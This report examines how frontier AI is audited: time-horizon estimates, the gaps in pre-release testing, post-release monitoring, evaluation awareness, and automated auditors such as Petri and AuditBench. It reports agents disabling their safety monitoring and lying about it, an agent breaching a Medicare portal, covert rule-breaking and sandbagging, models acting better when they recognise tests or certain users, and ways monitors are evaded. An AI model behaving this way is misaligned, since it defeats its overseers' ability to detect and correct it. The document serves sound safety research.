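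To estimate h accurately, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Suppose its longest tasks take people 16 hours, and b is 1. If a model solves eight of ten such tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 64 hours, and if it solves nine, 144 hours. One extra success more than doubles the estimate, and both estimates are far longer than any task METR has given the model.

This problem became serious in early 2026. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, and that change alone raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% (METR, 2026). By March the set was nearly saturated again, as Ajeya Cotra of METR explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and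 GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon.

METR published a new version in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that models can complete is still growing exponentially when software can check the result. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do less well on real work for its employees than on METR's original tasks.

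Outside researchers have also checked the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

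A second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined the human times, which METR treats as exact even though some come from a few attempts or from guesses. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%. Individual time horizons were less certain. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

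Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what a particular new model can do, which is what an assessor advising on next week's release needs to know.

### What a test just before release misses

Even an accurate test can come too late. In January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous before their public release, and that testing them just before release does not manage the risk adequately. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks before releasing it. For example, METR recorded its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the model came out. Anthropic's researchers could have been relying on it, or on something stronger, in the meantime.

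METR reported in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and it found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed. METR might worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether behaviour had really improved, assessors would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they do not get in an ordinary pre-release test.

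Apollo Research wants outsiders to start even earlier, by assessing the training run, because it thinks they could understand scheming better by studying how it emerges. Apollo accepts that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building a product, and that one outside group could develop those skills and apply them at several companies. The group could examine confidential material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo itself sells or supplies this kind of expertise. It acknowledges that the plan works only if many developers take part.

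Developers also change models after release. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names, while some of its products kept using the July versions. OpenAI added the month in its safety documentation to tell them apart. An employer whose hiring software runs on "GPT-5.6 Sol" would need to ask the vendor which version the software uses and whether anyone has tested that version.

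A model that stays the same can still become more capable when someone connects it to a search engine or builds a better scaffold for it. AISI has therefore proposed that assessors test a model when it passes the previous best during training or use, when its developer adds a major feature, and when outside advances let users get more out of it.

Harm also depends on the safeguards around the model. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested. That result is useful for judging the risk if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could get the finished product to do.

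These are good reasons to test at other times as well, but testing before release is still useful because developers use the results to choose safeguards. OpenAI treated all three original GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, and matched its protections to its findings. If it had waited for evidence from the public, it would have had to release the models first. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download has even more reason to test early, because it cannot take back the copies.

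Krywko reports the same disagreement in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, distrusts test environments, partly because models may recognise them. He wants assessors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling real use "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Both are right, and an assessor who has to choose should consider how bad the first failure could be. A hiring tool's mishandling of an application can be corrected, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon may do irreversible damage the first time.

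### What inspection after release can catch

After release, a system produces far more behaviour than any test could, which makes it hard to find the part that matters. Suppose a system performs a million runs a day and one run each day goes seriously wrong. An assessor who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts every day would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing that day's failure, and would take nearly three years on average to find one.

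Companies therefore use software to flag suspicious activity, and the results depend on how well that software works. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later did much the same at OpenAI. Agents can also interfere with the records. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

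OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI detected both cases, which counts in favour of its monitoring, but nobody can know how many others it missed.

Outsiders usually depend on the company to tell them what its monitoring finds. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Any May or June case first made public on that date came out at least 108 days after it happened. The July attack on Hugging Face became known much sooner, but it had an outside victim that could investigate for itself.

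Even when an AI incident affects an outside organization, the victim may not learn of it quickly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not find out until September. The delay was 9 to 17 weeks, depending on the exact dates. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

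Such a delay can include both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Better monitoring can shorten the first, but the second depends on the company's willingness or a legal duty to report. Either way, the people affected lose time they could have used to close the weakness and check what else the agent had done.

Late incident reports also hold back testing. OpenAI released its August versions of GPT-5.6 before the Australian government learned of the breach, so outside assessors who relied on public information could not have used the incident to design tests for those versions. Private sharing can be faster, as when OpenAI told METR about some internal incidents in time for the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also use incidents in their own tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions new test scenarios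 modelled on real incidents.

Repeat testing is the only inspection after release that outsiders can do without the developer's help, as long as they can buy access to the product. It can reveal unannounced changes. Maier points out that a company can adjust the quality of a model it hosts through settings customers cannot see, and that this need not involve a fault or bad intent.

Retesting a product such as hiring software after an update need not be expensive. Suppose the software treats equally qualified applicants consistently in 95% of test cases, and an update reduces this to 90%. An assessor would need about 430 separate cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. At the leaderboard average of $1.84 a run, testing each version would cost about $800. The assessor would also have to replace some cases from time to time, since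 a vendor that knew them all could adjust its software to pass.

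## Can tests be trusted when a model can tell it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. High costs and short deadlines limit how many tests an assessor can run, but running more tests would not solve this problem. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of its runs in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of an assessor's tests. The assessor will measure a failure rate of about 0.2%. A hundred times as many runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

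In general, if a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, fails at rate *f₁* in those tests and fails at rate *f₀* in the others, the measured failure rate is

a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀.

The assessor mainly wants to know *f₀*, because most real use does not look like a test. To work it out, the assessor needs to know how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

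### Recognising a test and acting on it

Models can recognise most conventional tests when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier runs and asked whether each was a test. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the runs from six groups of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It recognised most of the tests from exam-style questions and similar cues.

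Models mention being tested much less often when they aren't asked about it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs designed to detect scheming, and in none of the capability tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

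To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and let it continue from the edited text. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate experiment, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The original test had therefore understated how often o3 acted covertly when it wasn't thinking about being tested.

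Tests can also make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but giving it a purpose for the test changed its results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether that purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real work was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly.

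This may help explain a result for Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a quick experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

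Many models change their behavior little or not at all when they appear to be under observation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that tested 25 models for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily a model obeys when it appears to be observed and when it does not. Only five had a gap of more than 1%. An assessor therefore has to measure the gap for each model rather than apply a standard correction.

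### Recognising the person

In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce and elsewhere reported in *user awareness in frontier models* that models also behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows the model the logged-in user's email address. The researchers used this to present Claude with 280 different users while keeping the tasks the same.

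The users came in four groups of 70. One consisted of well-known people in AI, with a deliberate emphasis on safety researchers. Another had invented names but the same employers. The others were celebrities from outside AI and invented members of the American public, who served as the baseline. Claude had four tasks, with about 100 items in each:

- choose an action in an ethical dilemma, then say how likely it was to act that way in reality
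- estimate its chance of solving a difficult academic question
- grade an AI assistant's answer from 1 to 10
- respond to requests that might or might not be harmful

With well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the difficult questions. Its grades were 0.11 points lower. It used written reasoning more often, by 4 percentage points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller changes in the same direction, so the employer's name had some effect by itself.

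A few people had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own actions and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect. Zhong and colleagues stress that this reflects how the models respond to names, and they found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

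The team then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. It lowered confidence in 22 of them, significantly in 16. Other names may have a larger effect on other models. In a full repeat on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell's name ranked 45th, while the name of an invented Redwood Research employee ranked second.

Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, though their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

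The cause of this decline is uncertain. The models may never have needed to reason about the user in writing. Askell's name still lowered Claude Sonnet 5's confidence by about 5 points when the team switched off the model's reasoning. Training may also have taught models to leave such remarks out, a risk that Apollo Research raises about safety training in general. For the Sonnet models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which might omit a passing mention. Steinhardt, one of the study's authors, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

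An average change of one or two points would not change the conclusion of most audits. The study also relied mainly on models' self-reports, and a small pilot found no effect on some tasks with clearer answers, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating. But assessors often use invented people and companies in their tests, so the tests could miss behaviour that appears only with a particular real person.

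### More realistic tests and samples of real use

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones.

OpenAI used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But overall, its estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses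 its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other software. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate those tools' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real run 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

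Chiodo wants assessors to sample models that do not detect they are being watched. Steinhardt objects that such samples come too late to reveal new problems. The o3 experiment supports Chiodo's distrust of tests. Simulation partly addresses both concerns, because it uses real requests but runs before release. In a retrospective check, it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

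It does not fully answer Steinhardt, though. Old conversations contain no requests that depend on a feature nobody has used yet, and a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. Assessors still need artificial tests for such dangers, even if the model recognises that it is being tested.

Outsiders also lack the private conversations that make the method work best. With WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions are still accurate enough to give an outside assessor a rough idea of how common a known problem will be.

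### Examining a model's internal activity

Researchers can look for signs in a model's internal activity that it has recognised a test, even when it does not say so. They train a probe, a simple program that reads the numbers inside the model as it works, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could do this in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means that, given one prompt of each kind, the probe ranks the test prompt as more likely to be a test 70% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, so a probe near 0.7 makes many mistakes.

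Probes can still detect much that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview recognized it was being tested without saying so in 6.5% of cases, and mentioned it in 0.8%. But detecting this recognition does not show that it affected the outcome.

Researchers can check that by suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test and running the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This method comes closer to measuring *f₀*, although suppressing a signal may disturb other parts of the model's work. It also requires access that outside assessors rarely get.

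Reading a model's full written reasoning requires less access, but assessors may not always be able to do it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that competition may lead developers to build models that no longer reason in text people can read.

### What an audit can still claim

A finding that a model can do something dangerous holds even if the model knew it was being tested. A model that breaks into a practice network, for example, has the skill to do so. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that a model lacks the skill, because the model might have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

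Misconduct in a test likewise shows that the model is capable of it, although Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the test may overstate how often it happens. An auditor who finds no deception in 1,000 runs of a stated kind can report that result, but cannot conclude from those runs alone that the model does not deceive people. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) argue that safety claims based on tests must allow for the possibility that the system understands its situation and behaves strategically.

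The auditor should also report how often the model recognised the tests and how its behaviour changed when it did. For o3, that would mean publishing the 24.2% rate of covert actions alongside the 13.2%. Developers do not always report both. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated review found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

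Suppose an auditor sees no failures in 1,000 runs but sets aside 43% of them because the model seemed to recognize the test. By the 3/n rule, the auditor can use the remaining 570 runs to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 190, compared with 1 in 330 for all 1,000. Even that may be too optimistic, because the review could have missed some cases of recognition, and the runs that seemed real to the model may have been those that gave it the least incentive to misbehave.

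An auditor of hiring software can often make a stronger claim than one testing whether a frontier model would try to escape its developer's control. Employers have thousands of real applications, and changing only the applicant's name gives the model few clues that it is being tested. The auditor of the frontier model has far fewer real cases to copy.

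## Can AI be used to audit AI?

People cannot read everything that AI systems now produce. If each transcript takes half an hour to read, checking every run of a system that performs a million runs a day would take 62,500 people working eight hours a day. If the developer doubled its computing power, and the number of runs with it, it would need another 62,500 readers. Some developers and researchers want AI to do most of the reading and testing, because extra computing power can run more AI inspectors as well as more agents. People would decide what to look for and check the results.

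Developers argue most openly for using AI to audit AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports Anthropic's view that AI behaviour has become too varied and complex for researchers to test by hand. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. OpenAI considers this crucial because its safeguards would then improve along with the models they must contain.

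Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge is more sceptical. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) quotes him describing a field "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, called that inquiry a "slop-vestigation" because AI did so much of the reading. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and have poorly understood limits. But the shortage of human time is also the reason to use these tools, so whether they help depends largely on how flawed they are.

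### An automated audit, step by step

The best-known tool for this work is Petri, free software that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. An audit of a hiring agent with a tool like Petri might go as follows:

1. A person states a concern in ordinary language, such as "Would this agent hide its own mistake from the employer?"
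2. An AI model, called the auditor, turns the concern into a scenario. It might invent a company, a vacancy and 40 applicants whom the agent has already rejected because it used the wrong job description.
3. The auditor plays the employer and imitates the agent's tools. When the agent opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents. When the agent sends an email, nobody receives it, and the auditor writes the reply.
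4. A second model, called the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other misconduct.
5. People read the transcripts with the worst scores and a sample of the others, because the judge may mistake a clumsy explanation for a lie or miss a real one.

Anthropic says that testing an idea with Petri takes only minutes of hands-on work. This lets a researcher try hundreds of scenarios that would each have taken hours to write and act out by hand. In its first trial, on 14 leading models, Petri found deception and cases of whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing by the people it works for.

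The current version, Petri 3.0, dates from May 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic gave control of the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software. Anthropic hopes this will persuade other companies that the results are neutral. The new version separates the auditor from the model under test, so users can adjust each independently. It also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas Petri searches widely.

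Anthropic has put much of its recent work on Petri into making audits harder for models to recognise. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to do this, along with 70 new scenarios. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which runs the audit with the instructions and scaffold the model has in real use.

Audits look much more realistic when the auditor has real materials to work with. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared Petri's transcripts with real programming sessions, using a "realism win rate" that would be about 50% if the two were indistinguishable. Ordinary audits for reward hacking (gaming the way work is graded) scored 4.6%. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and program code raised the rate to 32.8%. The models did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits,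 which suggests that the less realistic ones had not badly distorted this measurement.

### Tests with planted flaws

An auditor's accuracy is hard to measure on an ordinary model because nobody has a complete list of the model's flaws. Researchers get around this by training a flaw into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an exercise with teams of human researchers. In July 2025 Anthropic reported results for AI agents doing similar work.

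One of these agents held hundreds of conversations with a model at once, looking for prompts that produced worrying behaviour. VentureBeat reports that the agent found seven of ten planted flaws. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. A second agent built and ran tests for suspected flaws. Anthropic tried it five times on each model, and it found at least one flaw in each model, but did not consistently find the same ones.

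Both agents had trouble with subtle flaws, such as a model's tendency to promote itself or deliberately do poor work on AI research. They also struggled with flaws that rarely have a chance to appear. One model, for example, wrote programs that passed the known tests without solving the underlying problem. An auditor could talk to it for hours about other subjects without noticing this flaw.

A much larger experiment followed in March 2026. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered the user, while others had a secret political loyalty or argued against AI regulation. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or specially written documents. It then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave four versions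 of each behaviour.

Before training against confession, models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour in answer to about 51% of direct questions. After the more effective of the two training methods, they did so in answer to about 2%.

The auditor was an AI agent that talked to the model, kept notes and then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent 13 different sets of tools and ran it 16 times on every model with each set, for a total of 11,648 audits. A human auditor doing one audit a day would need about 47 working years.

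The agent identified the behaviour in about 37% of audits using conversation alone. This rose to just over 50% with the best tools, which used a separate model to produce a wide range of prompts and gave the agent all the answers at once. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity helped less on average but sometimes made a large difference. One that describes this activity in words raised the success rate from 0 to 88% for one group of models that opposed AI regulation.

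The agent usually missed behaviours that appeared only in particular circumstances. One set of models praised everything Anthropic researchers showed them but gave everyone else normal feedback. The agent had no reason to claim it worked for Anthropic, so it saw only the normal feedback. It found the flaw when a tool got the model to write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned from examples with Anthropic staff, so it produced lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic", which the agent could then try.

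The 37% is an average across behaviours that the agent finds nearly every time and others that it almost never finds. Repeating an audit therefore adds little, as with benchmark questions that a model nearly always gets wrong. To find the behaviours it usually misses, the agent needs different tools or a better idea of where to look.

The agent also sometimes failed to identify the hidden behaviour even when a tool's output contained enough evidence to do so. It often used a helpful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It also followed false leads, and sometimes it saw the right behaviour but dismissed it as incidental.

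The scoring was also generous, because the agent had ten guesses and every model had a flaw to find. A real auditor has to decide whether a model has a flaw at all, and ten false reports about a sound model would waste a lot of people's time.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor examined five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. The audit identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two models. The result is encouraging but rests on very few models. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5% of the time. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result applies only to open sabotage.

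Automated testing has done better where success is easy to recognise. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the filters that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons, and hundreds have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that found at least as many serious weaknesses as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* states that the company reached the goal in October, after comparing its automated system with payment programmes that ran from April to September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but whether an attack gets past a filter is less open to interpretation than a sign of secret loyalty.

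### A hundred cases in 100,000 transcripts

AI can also search records of real use for faults. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a model studies users' responses to find faults nobody had predicted. For example, a user who writes "I never asked you to delete that" has pointed out a problem that testers may not have written a scenario for. The method depends on users noticing faults, so it is weaker for those they cannot see, such as an applicant's unfair rejection.

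Suppose an automated auditor reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misconduct. If it catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises 80 genuine alarms and 999 false ones, and misses 20 cases. At 30 minutes each, people would need about 540 hours to check the flagged transcripts, compared with 50,000 hours to read every transcript. One person could finish in three or four months instead of 25 years.

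The auditor wrongly flags just 1% of innocent transcripts, but these outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so only 7% of its alarms are genuine. If misconduct were ten times rarer, reviewers would find eight genuine cases among about a thousand false alarms, and they might grow tired and start dismissing every alarm.

An assessor can make the auditor more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. The assessor can also have a second AI check the alarms before people see them. The table assumes that this check dismisses 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 5% of the genuine ones.

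| Auditor | Transcripts for people to read | Hours | Cases still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,079 | 540 | 20 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 5,090 | 2,545 | 5 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1%, then a second AI check | 176 | 88 | 24 |

The second check may be the best choice for a hiring tool, where someone can correct a missed case later. A developer checking for agents that try to disable its security systems should be willing to pay for the extra 2,000 hours in the middle row.

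Reading the transcripts can also be expensive. If there are 100,000 transcripts of 115,000 tokens each, reading all 11.5 billion tokens would cost about $1,150 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $172,500 with Claude Opus 4.1 at September 2025 prices. Assessors can save money by having a cheap model read everything and a stronger one read only what the cheap model flags, but the stronger model will never read what the cheap one missed.

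### Estimating what the auditor missed

In real life nobody tells the assessor that 20 cases are hidden. One way to estimate the number is to plant cases. The assessor mixes 200 transcripts with known misconduct into the 100,000 and counts how many the auditor flags. If it flags 160, its estimated catch rate, *c*, is 80%. If people have also confirmed *F* genuine cases among the other alarms, the estimated number of missed cases is

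F × (1 − c) / c.

With 80 confirmed cases, the estimated number of missed cases is 80 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 20. The estimate is rough, because a score of 160 out of 200 is compatible with a true catch rate from 74 to 85%. That alone gives a range of 14 to 28 missed cases. The range widens to about 8 to 32 after allowing for chance in which real cases the auditor caught.

The larger danger is that the planted cases are easier to detect than the real ones. If the auditor catches 80% of the planted cases but only 40% of the real ones, then its 80 genuine alarms come from 200 real cases, and it has missed 120. AuditBench suggests that this could easily happen, because its agent's success varied greatly with the type of behaviour and with how the researchers had trained the model to show it. Planted cases should therefore vary in kind and difficulty, and the assessor should report a catch rate for each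 kind.

The assessor can instead have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the auditor did not flag. This requires no guesses about what real misconduct looks like, but it works poorly when misconduct is rare. In the example, 20 cases are hidden among 98,921 unflagged transcripts. If people read 1,000 of them, which takes 500 hours, they have an 82% chance of finding nothing. By the 3/n rule, a clean sample of that size would still be compatible with almost 300 hidden cases. To find three cases on average, people would have to read about 15,000 transcripts, which would take 7,400 hours.

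A better sample concentrates on the transcripts that the auditor almost flagged. If 15 of the 20 hidden cases were among the 2,000 most suspicious unflagged transcripts, people could find them in 1,000 hours. A smaller random sample of the rest might still reveal a kind of misconduct that the auditor doesn't rate as suspicious at all.

Developers use both approaches. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic as well as tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which resemble planted cases.

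### Shared blind spots

An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the model it audits. Two models from one company may have learned from much of the same text and had similar training in what counts as acceptable. If that training led the first model to treat tidying up an embarrassing log file as acceptable, the second may fail to flag it when reviewing the transcript. This is a practical risk. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models.

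A second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two auditors each catch 80% of the 100 cases and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If their errors are independent, together they miss only four cases, and people have about 1,040 hours of alarms to check. If both auditors miss the same cases, they still miss 20 together.

Shared blind spots can also make an audit look much better than it is. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An assessor can use the same method with two auditors to estimate the total number of cases. If each auditor finds 80 cases and 64 of those cases are found by both, the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is correct.

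But suppose neither auditor can recognise 40 of the 100 cases, and each catches 80% of the other 60. Each finds 48, and about 38 of these are the same cases. The same calculation gives a total of about 60. The auditors have found 58 between them, so the assessor concludes that only two are missing, when the real number is 42. Close agreement between two similar auditors is therefore weak evidence that they have found everything.

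The natural reply is to combine auditors from different companies, and to combine AI reading with other kinds of checks. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, who makes a similar case for tools that read a model's internal activity. He argues that such a tool adds value if it has "some signal and is de-correlated", even if it misses a lot. A mediocre second check can be more useful than an excellent one that misses the same problems as the first.

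Henry's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios Anthropic had built to tempt it, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the signals linked to this suspicion, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6, misconduct rose to 8 or 9% with some settings, although most gave between 0 and 5%. A judge reading the original transcripts could not have found the problem, because they contained no misconduct.

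An AI auditor might also be lenient towards a model from its own family, either because the two share the same standards or, more worryingly, because the auditor is deliberately protecting it. AuditBench does not show how common this is, because its investigator ran on Anthropic's software and the models it examined came from Meta.

An assessor can measure favouritism by planting the same kinds of misconduct in transcripts from the auditor's own model family and from other families. If the auditor catches 80% of cases from other families but only 70% from its own, the assessor would need about 290 planted cases in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Evaluation awareness can also undermine this test, because an auditor that recognises planted cases could be lenient only on cases it classifies as real.

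### Checking the auditor

People can check an AI auditor by testing it on cases where they already know the answer, so the chain of auditors auditing auditors can be short. Testing it on 200 planted transcripts is far less work than reading 100,000 real ones. But this check depends on people being able to tell what a transcript shows. If agents' work becomes too complex for experts to follow, they will not be able to write realistic test cases or judge the auditor's alarms.

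Auditors need to be checked for more than accuracy, because one that catches 95% of misconduct in the transcripts it reads can still be of little use if nobody sends it the important ones. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outsiders examine separately whether monitors cover all of a company's internal use, whether they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and whether the monitors themselves deserve trust. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has begun piloting this kind of work with OpenAI and so has a stake in the proposal. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), which covers METR and Redwood Research's examination of OpenAI's monitoring, likewise concentrates on how much agent activity the monitoring covered and whether agents could disable it.

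The hardest case is when the best AI model available for an audit belongs to the company being audited. Weaker models may fail to follow what a stronger one is doing, and a company's newest model may be available only inside the company. TNW observed that in the Hugging Face inquiry, the same company supplied the tool, funded the work and was its subject. An assessor who refuses to use the company's model may miss things it would have found, but one who uses it relies on a system that the company trained and can change.

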